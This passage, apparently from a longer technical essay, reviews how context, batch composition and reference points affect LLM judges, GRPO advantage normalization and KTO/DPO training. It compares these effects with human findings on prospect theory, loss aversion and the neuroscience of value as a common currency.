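Judge models are different because developers often show them several items at once. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested one model of this general kind, Jev, which picks from a list of options. On one dataset, adding an option that was random, unrelated or merely similar to an existing one changed Jev's top choice for 5–6% of items, and adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed it for 15%. Among items where the original choice was close, the figures were 14–16% and 31%.

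Jev therefore violates IIA, but in the same way as "cat" and "feline". When the extra option resembled the wrong answer, it took probability from the wrong answer and shifted the odds toward the right one. The predictions were specified before the experiment, and this result rejected the decoy effect. It doesn't fit normalization well either, since both rules for rescaling value depend on how good the extra option is, not on what it resembles.

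Developers also save money by putting unrelated items in one prompt and asking the judge for a verdict on each. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much those verdicts depend on the other items in the batch. Nine open models rated 2,000 social-media comments for harm and graded 2,000 short student answers, and the five smaller models also gave star ratings to 2,000 reviews. Each model judged every item alone and in random batches of 25. The table shows the share of decisions, such as whether a student's answer is correct, that changed when the researchers put the same item in a new random batch. They also tested trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, and the last column shows how far the effect of a new batch exceeded the largest effect of those changes.

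| Models and task | Decisions changed by a new batch | Excess over trivial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with 4–9 billion parameters, harm and grading | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Four models with 14–32 billion parameters, harm and grading | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Five models with 4–9 billion parameters, star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

One model graded a student's correct answer as correct when it saw the answer alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third. Ordinary accuracy checks would barely detect such changes. For the five smaller models, a standard measure of how well verdicts separate items that people labeled differently changed by at most 0.033 between single-item and batched grading. A slight change in the underlying score can still flip the verdict on an item near the threshold. Under the researchers' statistical model, if the batch accounts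 for only 1% of the variation in scores, a new batch can flip about 4.5% of decisions.

Most of this batch effect does not fit divisive or range normalization, even though people also judge items relative to the others they see. Batches can differ in which items they contain, the order of those items, and the position of the item being judged. The divisive and range rules depend only on the contents, since shuffling a list changes neither its total nor its extremes. Xie and Alanwar separated these influences and found that order and position accounted for most of the variation between batches. In their most precise estimate, the main effect of the contents accounted for 11–22%. This smaller effect is real, and it is one reason why a majority vote over nine orderings of each batch still left more than half of the changed decisions in place.

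Normalization predicts that an average answer will get a lower grade among excellent answers than among poor ones, so an effect of the other items' contents need not be normalization. Xie and Alanwar drew the other items at random and did not test this prediction. They did find that a judge's own earlier verdicts matter as well as the other items' texts. Replacing those verdicts with ones from another batch, while keeping the texts the same, changed 7–23% of decisions. A better test of normalization would hold an item's position fixed and vary only the quality of the items around it. Chen, Liu and colleagues came closer to that in 2024, according to Xie and Alanwar's review of earlier work. They put relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed document and found contrast effects in the judge's ratings of it. Normalization predicts contrast, but contrast can have causes other than either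 rule.

The dependence on alternatives remains even when only two responses are compared at a time. To rank many models, developers sometimes have a judge compare each model's response with the same reference response, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the correlation with human judgments differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, which is comparable to or larger than the effect of changing the judge. When an anchor beats nearly every model, the comparisons provide little information about how those models rank against each other.

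Seeing alternatives can also make value estimates more accurate. In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) found that value functions became much more accurate when they also received other responses to the same prompt, labeled with their rewards. Those responses contain information about what earns reward and how the policy reasons. A score that changes with the alternatives therefore isn't necessarily distorted, because the change can come from using this information.

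### Relative value in language models

The judge experiments include no equivalent of the human transfer test, in which people choose between options they learned about separately. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) built such a test for language models in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*. They adapted five tasks from studies of people, including one by Bavard and Palminteri, and ran them 1,200 times in March and April 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The options were slot machines, identified by letter in the prompt. In the learning phase, each machine always appeared with the same one or two others. After each choice, the researchers updated the prompt with the payoffs of all the machines on offer, so the model could consult the complete record before choosing again. The model then chose between all possible pairs of machines, without feedback.

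Half the runs used a standard prompt that simply listed the payoffs. The other half added an explicit comparison of the payoffs in each round. This had opposite effects on the two phases:

| | Standard prompt | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice in the learning phase | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Best choice in the transfer test | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Transfer choices of the machine that had usually done better in its original set | 69.8% | 82.9% |

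The last row shows why transfer got worse. In one task, a chooser who always maximized payoffs would pick the machine with the better record against its old partners 62.5% of the time. The language models picked it 72.1% of the time with the standard prompt and 92.6% of the time with comparisons. They often chose a machine because it used to win, even though the machine now next to it paid more. This bias appeared in two of the five tasks with the standard prompt and in four with comparisons. The task from Bavard and Palminteri, the only one where it didn't appear with comparisons, could not have revealed it because the worse machine never had the better record in any of the choices.

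People show the same trade-off when it is easy to see which option is best in each set. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the preprint of the study, describes the language models' choices with a formula much like the one Molinaro and Collins use for people:

value = (1 − ω) · (absolute payoff) + ω · (relative payoff)

The absolute payoff is the payoff's position in the range of everything seen so far, and the relative payoff is its position in the range of the current round. When ω is 1, the formula is the range rule applied to each round. A simple learning model with this formula described the choices well.

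Language models behave like humans here, but the cause may differ. Efficient coding explains human rescaling by the limited range in which neurons fire, but a language model with every payoff in its prompt could in principle average them and choose correctly. Hayes and colleagues also report preliminary signs of relative value in the internal activity of a language model trained only to predict text, which suggests that training to follow instructions isn't the only source of the bias.

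These four models are now far behind the best available, and no later study appears to have repeated the tasks on newer ones. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the closest recent work, had ten language models report feelings about winning or losing sums of money. When a model rated each amount by itself, its reports followed a smooth curve. The reports changed when other outcomes were present, and they did not fully correspond to what the models chose. This supports the idea that language models evaluate outcomes relative to context, but not that they store relative values and use them in new choices.

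None of this shows that a reward model has the bias. Hayes and colleagues put the competing payoffs in the prompt, where the language model could compare them. A reward model may keep some of the mechanisms of the language model it was built from, but when its input is a single response, it has no alternatives to compare.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Normalization does enter training at a later step, after the reward model has given its scores. Many developers train policies with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight or sixteen, and each receives a reward. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from each response:

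advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A response's advantage therefore depends on the other responses the policy generated, even if its reward does not.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of the division with two groups of responses. One group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first contains a bad response and an excellent one, while the three responses in the second are nearly tied.

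| Rewards | Standard deviation | After subtracting the mean | After dividing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.41 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Range normalization would also make these groups identical, turning both into 0, 0.5 and 1. The simplest divisive rule would keep them distinct, turning the second group into 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Ignoring an added constant is useful because reward-model scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, and subtracting the mean is enough to remove it. GRPO also ignores the multiplier, which discards the size of the gaps between rewards.

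*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 and scores of 5 and 1 both become advantages of 1 and −1. Under the formula for ideal RLHF training, the larger gap should produce a much stronger preference for the better response, but here both gaps push the policy equally hard.

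Rescaling led people to make bad choices between options from different contexts. A policy doesn't have this problem, since it never has to choose between answers to different prompts. But it does lose information about which prompts matter, so a group of answers nearly equal in quality influences training as much as a group with large differences. Developers can't always restore this information by hand. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if they multiply pass-or-fail rewards on some prompts to give those prompts more weight, the division used in rescaling cancels the multiplier.

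### Does dropping the division help?

The division makes most sense for the pass-or-fail rewards that GRPO began with. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect exactly. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The size of the update is then proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when four responses are correct and 0.33 when only one is. With the division, the update for the group with one correct response is 66% as large as for the evenly split group, compared with 44% without it. The division therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more influence relative to those in between.

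The division can help with hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts whose difficulty matched a real collection of math problems. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own setting to adjust, so the simulation leaves out how learning on one prompt affects another in a real language model.

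Subtracting the mean alone also leaves the advantage dependent on the group. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer should have an advantage of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. But a group of eight wrong answers produces no update, and a group of eight with any correct answers has an average reward of at least 0.125, so a correct answer's advantage is at most 0.875. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this training underrates correct answers to hard problems and penalizes wrong answers to easy ones too little. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

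Reward models give graded scores, which makes dividing by the group's standard deviation riskier. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with at most sixteen pass-or-fail responses, a group that contains both outcomes has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Since the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, the division changes the relative weight of such groups by a factor of about two at most. Graded rewards have no such minimum. If seven responses tie and an eighth scores a thousandth of a point higher, the eighth gets the same advantage as one correct answer among seven wrong ones. When the scores are noisy, a gap that small may be due to chance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting training noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a lower bound a hundred times as high, other things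 being equal.

Weng and colleagues compared training with and without the division, using graded rewards built from written criteria, an overall grade and automatic checks. The version without the division multiplied every advantage by 6 instead. The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one without the division then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both on the training reward and on a test of following instructions. They present this as a diagnostic run, not a main result, and it used one fairly small policy.

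*AlphaBet* (2026) provides stronger evidence from forecasting, where the size of a reward plainly matters. It trained a language model with proper scoring rules, which make an honest probability the best report, just as a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction makes an honest bid the best bid. With the division, the model's probabilities got steadily worse under both scoring rules, mainly by becoming overconfident, though it picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before.

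A small example shows how the division can cause this. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a group contains forecasts of 85%, 90% and 95%. The reward is the negative squared error, as in the Brier score that *AlphaBet* used. If the event happens, the 95% forecast beats the group's average by 0.009. If it doesn't, the 95% forecast falls below the average by 0.091. Because the event is nine times as likely to happen as not, the frequent gain and the rare loss nearly cancel, and the 90% forecast does best on average. After the division, the gain is 1.11 and the loss is 1.24. The rare loss no longer offsets the frequent gains, so training pushes the policy toward 95%.

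Other experiments found that the division made little difference or helped. In the simulated control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, average scores with and without the division were within 0.003 of each other in all but one setting. In the two tasks where the researchers tracked the spread of rewards, the spread was fairly similar from group to group, so the division could cause little distortion. *GDPO* (2026) trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the models used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, although their accuracy on the tasks hardly changed.

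Developers have options besides keeping or dropping the division. *GDPO* normalized each of its two rewards separately, which raised correct formatting to 81% and improved accuracy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyzes a version that divides by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of prompts instead of within each group. Nearly equal rewards within a group then stay nearly equal, and each group's influence is proportional to its share of the variation in rewards. Dividing by the batch-wide spread is closer to the slow adaptation that Zimmermann and colleagues describe in OFC neurons.

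## Reference points, gains and losses

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale of the rewards, as normalization does, and subtracting the mean moves their zero point. People also judge outcomes relative to a zero point that can move, the reference point, and economists call this reference dependence. For example, a $2,000 bonus is a gain to an employee who expected nothing and a loss to one who expected $5,000.

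A reference point affects choices only if people treat gains and losses differently, because subtracting it from every payoff leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged. With a reference point of 50, payoffs of 14, 50 and 86 become −36, 0 and 36, and neighboring payoffs are still 36 apart. Range normalization would change those gaps.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described that difference in prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Its value function has one formula for outcomes at or above the reference point z and another for outcomes below it:

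v(x) = (x − z)^α if x ≥ z

v(x) = −λ(z − x)^α if x < z

The exponent α sets the curvature. When it is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The multiplier λ sets loss aversion, which is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. In the 1992 experiments, the median values were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. A gain of 10 is then worth 10^0.88, or about 7.6, and a loss of 10 is worth −2.25 × 7.6, or about −17.1. Someone with these values would turn down an even chance of winning or losing $10, and would keep refusing until the prize reached about $25. (Prospect theory also adjusts probabilities, which these examples leave out.)

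Suppose someone can have $10 for certain or a 50% chance of $20. If she expected nothing, the certain $10 is worth 7.6 and the gamble is worth half of 20^0.88, or 7.0, so she takes the money. If she expected $20, the certain $10 falls $10 short and is worth −17.1, while the gamble is worth −15.7, so she gambles, even though the amounts she could receive are the same.

### Gains and losses in the brain

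Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, scanned 16 people with fMRI while they accepted or rejected 256 gambles. Each gamble offered an even chance of winning $10 to $40 or losing $5 to $20. A week before the scan, the researchers gave each person $30, and they later paid out on one decision from each of three scanning runs. They didn't reveal any results during the runs, so the scans recorded people considering a gamble rather than reacting to its outcome. The median participant was 1.93 times as sensitive to losses as to gains, and individual ratios ranged from 0.99 to 6.75.

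The researchers found that activity in the striatum and vmPFC rose with the potential gain and fell with the potential loss, as if one system valued both. For most people, the fall per dollar was steeper than the rise (14 of 16 in the striatum and 13 of 16 in vmPFC). People with a larger difference between the two slopes in the ventral striatum were also more loss averse in their choices. The researchers found no region where activity rose with the size of the potential loss, as it should in regions such as the amygdala if loss aversion comes from fear or anxiety.

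The design allows another possible explanation for the measured ratio of 1.93. The gains spanned $30 and the losses only $15. If people rescaled each by its own range, a dollar of loss would count about twice as much as a dollar of gain, even if they were not averse to losses.

Canessa, Crespi and colleagues (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, scanned 56 people as they considered 104 gambles, with gains and losses drawn from the same range of 1 to 99 units. They also found regions that responded to gains and losses in opposite directions. Unlike Tom and colleagues, however, they found that the amygdala and posterior insula specifically tracked the size of the potential loss. They cite earlier work in which damage to the amygdala eliminated loss aversion. But in *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in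 low-anxious individuals*, a cluster that included part of the amygdala tracked the overall value of the gamble, gains as well as losses. So it is still unclear whether losses involve a separate system.

Loss aversion also varies with circumstances. *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion* reports an experiment in which participants suddenly gained or lost money between gambles. After a loss, they were more loss averse if they believed their own decisions had caused it than if they thought it was random. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person weights losses by a fixed multiplier.

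Ownership can set the reference point too. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The lecture slides *Reference Dependent Preferences* show how loss aversion could produce it. Suppose a mug is worth $9 to someone whose λ is 2.25, and money has a constant value per dollar. If she is buying, the mug is a gain and the payment is a loss, so she will pay at most 9 / 2.25, or $4. If she already owns the mug, giving it up is the loss, and she will want at least 9 × 2.25, or $20.25.

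That fivefold gap assumes that money spent feels like a loss. *Neural evidence for Reference-dependence in real-market-transactions* (2007) reports amygdala activation when people sold but not when they bought, and interprets it as loss aversion for possessions. If only giving up the mug counts as a loss, the buyer will pay the full $9 and the gap shrinks to a factor of 2.25. The endowment effect may not require loss aversion. Buyers and sellers may instead use the item's usual price as their reference point and refuse what looks like a bad deal.

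In *The neurobiology of reference-dependent value computation*, De Martino and colleagues (2009) scanned people who were buying and selling lottery tickets. The participants valued tickets more when they owned them. Activity in OFC and the dorsal striatum tracked measures such as a ticket's expected value, which doesn't depend on who owns it. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked how much the reference point had distorted a person's prices. A model trained on brain activity might therefore learn reference-dependent or reference-independent values, depending on which region the data came from.

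### A score without a zero

A reward model's scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so subtracting 1.5 from every score for a prompt leaves every predicted preference the same. But the subtraction would change how a person with a reference point at zero values the outcomes. Under prospect theory, scores of 2 and 1 are both gains, worth 1.84 and 1. After the subtraction they become 0.5 and −0.5, worth 0.54 and −1.22, so the gap in value grows from 0.84 to 1.76. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result in *KTO*, showing that two reward functions can predict the same preferences and lead to the same ideal policy while implying different values for a person whose reference point is fixed. Preference records alone therefore can't show where a person's gains end and losses begin.

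A reward model could still learn to score relative to expectations if the prompt reveals them. Prompts often include the earlier conversation, so a reward model might give a lower score to a one-line answer that follows several detailed ones. Researchers could test this by keeping the response fixed and varying the quality of the replies before it. KTO instead puts the reference point in the loss that trains the policy.

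### How KTO works

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses and treats changes in the policy's probabilities as rewards:

implied reward of a response = log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy as it was before this training. If training makes each token of a 300-token response 5% more probable, the response's implied reward is 300 × ln 1.05, or about 15. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, but replaces each score with the implied reward multiplied by a constant β.

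KTO trains on individual responses, each marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it doesn't need pairs of responses. It compares each response's implied reward, r, with a reference point, z, which is the average implied reward of the responses the policy would write. Generating those responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. They average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, replace a negative average with zero, and use the result for the whole batch.

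KTO then assigns a value to the response:

value of a desirable response = λ_D · σ(β(r − z))

value of an undesirable response = λ_U · σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, and λ_D and λ_U are weights that the developer chooses. The loss is the weight minus the value, so training favors placing desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z is 5 and r is 15. A desirable response then has a value of σ(1), or about 0.73, and a loss of 0.27, while an undesirable one has a value of 0.27 and a loss of 0.73.

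Making every response in the training data more probable doesn't help much, because z tends to rise too. The policy has to learn what distinguishes the desirable responses.

The logistic curve replaces prospect theory's power function, which is numerically unstable in training. It also flattens on both sides of the reference point, so KTO learns most from responses near z. With β at 0.1, a response whose reward is 50 above or below z has less than 3% of the influence of one at z, other things being equal. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. If those pairs are mislabeled, DPO fits the errors while KTO mostly ignores them. But KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

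By default, KTO gives desirable and undesirable examples the same weight of 1, so it is not loss averse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples up to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, but suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The weights depend on a response's label, not on whether it is currently above or below the reference point z. A desirable response below z keeps the weight λ_D, whereas it would count as a loss in prospect theory.

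KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows one model's accuracy on math problems (GSM8K) and a mixed set of hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training method | Math problems | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
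| KTO with a curve that flattens only for gains, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |

The reference point helped, but the shape of the curve mattered more. KTO still beat DPO by 9.5 points on the math problems without a reference point, but when it used the DPO-like curve, it lost most of its lead on those problems and all of it on the hard tasks.

### What "human-aware" means

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that DPO already contains some of prospect theory. They call a loss human-aware if it can be written as a non-decreasing value function of a response's implied reward minus a reference point. The reference point must be an average implied reward over some set of responses. DPO meets this definition because the rejected response's implied reward serves as the reference point for the preferred response.

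DPO's loss curve resembles loss aversion. With β at 1, the loss is 0.69 when both responses have the same implied reward. It falls by 0.38 if the preferred response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and rises by 0.62, about 1.6 times as much, if it is 1 lower. But this asymmetry comes from the logarithm in the loss, which ordinary reward models also use, and nobody fitted it to people's reactions to losses.

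This broad definition doesn't require loss aversion or a particular curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, not to claim that a simple loss function fully captures human behavior. They compared two human-aware methods with two others, and the human-aware ones did at least as well at every model size. The difference was significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The four methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that human-awareness was the cause.

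A reference point in the training loss does not make the learned score reference-dependent. In KTO, the reference point z affects how strongly each example changes the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that it "exists purely to control the loss saturation," meaning where the loss curve flattens. A response's implied reward is still the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, which doesn't include z. In DPO, too, a response's implied reward after training doesn't depend on which response it was paired with. KTO computes z from the probabilities of two language models, so z doesn't measure what any user expected. If a user has grown used to excellent answers and now finds an average one disappointing, neither method lowers that answer's implied reward unless the conversation in the prompt shows that the user's expectations have changed.

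### A reference model that moves

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added the adjustment of probabilities, the part of prospect theory that KTO had left out. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. For example, if a gamble has a 60% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying $100, a person might act as if the chances were 50% and 30%.

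They used this to explain why online training, in which the policy learns from responses it has just written, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. In their view, the policy's recent responses are closer to what people think it is likely to write. They then made two changes that apply to DPO, KTO or GRPO. The first replaces the reference model every few steps with a recent copy of the policy, so the standard of comparison moves as the policy improves. The second clips the ratio of each token's two probabilities to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, which limits how much any single token can contribute.

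In instruction-following tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often after online training as after offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap also required the clipping. In a math experiment with a smaller model, the changes let the researchers collect new responses 64 times less often without losing accuracy. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse in this experiment, but updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

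These results show that the method is useful, but they don't show that it works because it imitates human perception. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive text. They assumed that people distort the probabilities of responses in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes, and they list this assumption as a limitation. An up-to-date reference model and a limit on each token's influence could also help for purely technical reasons. Developers originally added clipping to earlier algorithms to keep training stable.

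### Gains and losses in language models

Reference dependence could also enter a reward model through the language model it was built from. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five language models choices among a safe, a moderate and a risky option, all with the same expected value. In a sports scenario, they chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% when the game was tied. The effect reversed in a career scenario, where they chose the safe option 87% of the time when the description emphasized losses and 42% when it emphasized gains. The effects disappeared when Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics, without the stories.

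The sports result is weak evidence for a reference point, because the losing team was 15 points down with two minutes left and so had good reason to take risks whatever its attitude to losses. The career result suggests that the models responded to the content of each story rather than applying a general rule for gains and losses.

Researchers can look for loss aversion in feelings as well as choices. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, describe a shopper who expects to pay $100 and then finds one store charging $80 and another charging $120. She rates how she feels about each of the three prices. She is loss averse if her rating changes more between $100 and $120 than between $100 and $80, and gain seeking if it changes less. People show less loss aversion in such ratings than in their choices, and the result depends on how researchers ask.

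*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* shows how much language models' ratings depend on the method of asking. The researchers asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When nine instruction-tuned models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents of their value functions were between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, a sum ten times as large gets a rating 2.3 times as strong, compared with 7.6 times for prospect theory's exponent of 0.88. With an exponent of 0.01, the rating barely changes.

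Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. A model trained only to predict text showed the same bias, so later training on human preferences is probably not the only cause. The researchers suggest the bias may come from human language, where positive words are more common than negative ones.

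GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also gave ratings in two other setups, one where they could see their own earlier ratings and one where they rated all the amounts in a single prompt. The table gives both models' exponents, including those from a second task about stock prices. An exponent of 1 would mean that ratings were proportional to the amount.

| How the models rated outcomes | Gambling | Stock prices |
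|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings visible | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

Rating everything at once made the ratings nearly linear. In the gambling task, it also removed GPT-5 nano's bias toward gains and gave Kimi K2.5 a slight bias toward losses. Part of the effect could come from the format, since a model may spread numbers out just because it is writing them in a list. But the ratings also became more linear when the models rated one amount at a time and could see their earlier answers.

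People also judge an option differently when they see it alone (separate evaluation) than when they see several side by side (joint evaluation). A shopper may not know whether a 60-watt-hour laptop battery is good until she sees a 90-watt-hour one next to it. Because some features affect her judgment only when she can compare, her preferences can reverse between the two settings. Comparison may affect gains and losses differently, however. It seems to bring out loss aversion in people, while in the two language models it mostly reduced the difference between gains and losses. When the nine models chose between gambles and certain amounts, which always involves a comparison, their estimated λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. A recent meta-analysis puts the human figure at about 1.96.

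A single set of ratings therefore can't show how a language model values outcomes in general, because the same model gives a steep curve or a nearly straight line depending on how researchers ask. The experiment tested language models' ratings of money, not reward models' scores for responses. Reward models combine the two kinds of evaluation, since annotators usually compare responses side by side and the model then scores each one alone. These scores don't have to be compressed like the isolated ratings, because training fits the differences between scores to people's choices. Judge models are closer to what the researchers tested, since they give grades in text and can grade responses separately or together. Developers could check for the same compression by having one judge grade the same responses both ways.

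## A common currency for unlike things

The gambles in experiments on loss aversion pay out in money, so every gain and loss is in the same units. Most choices are between things that don't share a unit. Someone choosing between an evening of overtime for $80 and dinner with friends has to compare the two, even though the dinner has no price. A popular view in neuroscience is that the brain makes such comparisons using a common currency, a single scale on which it values unlike goods.

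A reward model's scores for unlike things are comparable only if something in training made them so. Reward models seem to have a common currency by design because one network scores poems, medical advice and computer code, and every score is a number.

### Three claims about one scale

People who call value a common currency may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a single scale can describe a person's choices, which requires only that the choices are consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scale fits, because A would have to be worth more than itself. If the choices are consistent, an economist can assign numbers to the options without knowing how the person chose. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry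 but may never have studied it.

A stronger claim is that the brain computes such a scale and uses it to choose. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends this claim, on a definition where the scale must represent both which option is better and by how much. The brain could choose without such a scale by following fixed rules, repeating whatever it has done most often, or ranking the options without measuring the gaps between them.

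The third claim is that one brain region, usually said to be vmPFC or OFC, represents value on this scale. This could be false even if the brain does compute a single scale, because the computation could be spread across many regions.

### Evidence from brain imaging

Sripada lists three findings about the ventral striatum and vmPFC. Activity in both regions rises with the expected value of an offer, does so for goods as different as food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and predicts how people trade such goods against each other. For the first two findings, Sripada cites, among other work, a 2013 meta-analysis of fMRI experiments by Bartra, McGuire and Kable. But the pattern has exceptions, such as the environmental proposals in the experiment by Khaw and colleagues.

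Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't prove that the brain uses one code. Each point in an fMRI image averages over very many neurons, so a region could respond to both food and money because it contains separate groups of neurons for each. Decoding is a stricter test, in which researchers train a classifier to read value from brain activity recorded while people consider one kind of thing, then test it on activity recorded for another. If the classifier still works, the two sets of activity have something in common.

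Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, applied this test to sounds and images. Twenty people repeatedly chose between two options, which could be tones of different pitch, checkerboards of different colors, or one of each. Money was available on about a third of trials, and each option's share of those rewards kept changing, so participants had to track recent rewards. The researchers estimated each option's current value from those rewards and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it.

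In OFC, activity tracking the value of tones peaked about two centimeters from activity tracking the value of checkerboards, but in vmPFC the two areas overlapped. Consistent with this, classifiers could decode the value of tones or of checkerboards from either region, but a classifier trained on one worked on the other only in vmPFC.

This is good evidence that vmPFC carries a signal that doesn't depend on the sense involved, but it falls short of a common currency in two ways. First, tones and checkerboards were both rewarded with money, so the experiment varied the cues but not the good. A classifier that reads the value of a tone and of a checkerboard might still fail to read the value of a dinner with friends. Second, vmPFC was also active in a control task with no values to track, in which participants followed a colored signal to switch options or stay. Dang and colleagues take this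 to mean that the region represents the final choice, whether or not value determined it. The evidence for separate signals in OFC also has a weakness, because although the overall pattern was statistically significant, neither OFC area responded significantly more to its own kind of cue than to the other. The decoding analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

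### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv doubt that people normally compute values. They accept that the brain can do it when necessary, but they think it's hard work that people can usually avoid. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car will take the orange, and a person who needs to get across town will take the car, without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for an apartment could pick the cheapest, or the one that is best on the most attributes. In laboratory studies where people have to uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute and then move to the next. If they were computing a value for each option, it would make more sense to finish one option before starting another.

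Neurons whose firing rises with value may not represent value. Hayden and Niv point out that anything that affects choice will correlate with value, including attention and the vigor of a planned movement. A neuron could also respond to an option's identity and only appear to respond to its value. Suppose an experiment uses three juices, and a neuron happens to fire at a different rate for each. There are six possible orders for the three rates. One matches the animal's order of preference and another reverses it, so a third of such neurons would look like value neurons by chance. With five juices the figure is 1 in 60, so results from experiments with more options are harder to explain this way.

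They propose a test to distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that encode the identity of a picture. If a monkey sees two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together for the first time, neurons that encode value should respond as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml, because the total amount of juice is the same. There is no reason to expect this of neurons that encode a picture's identity. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

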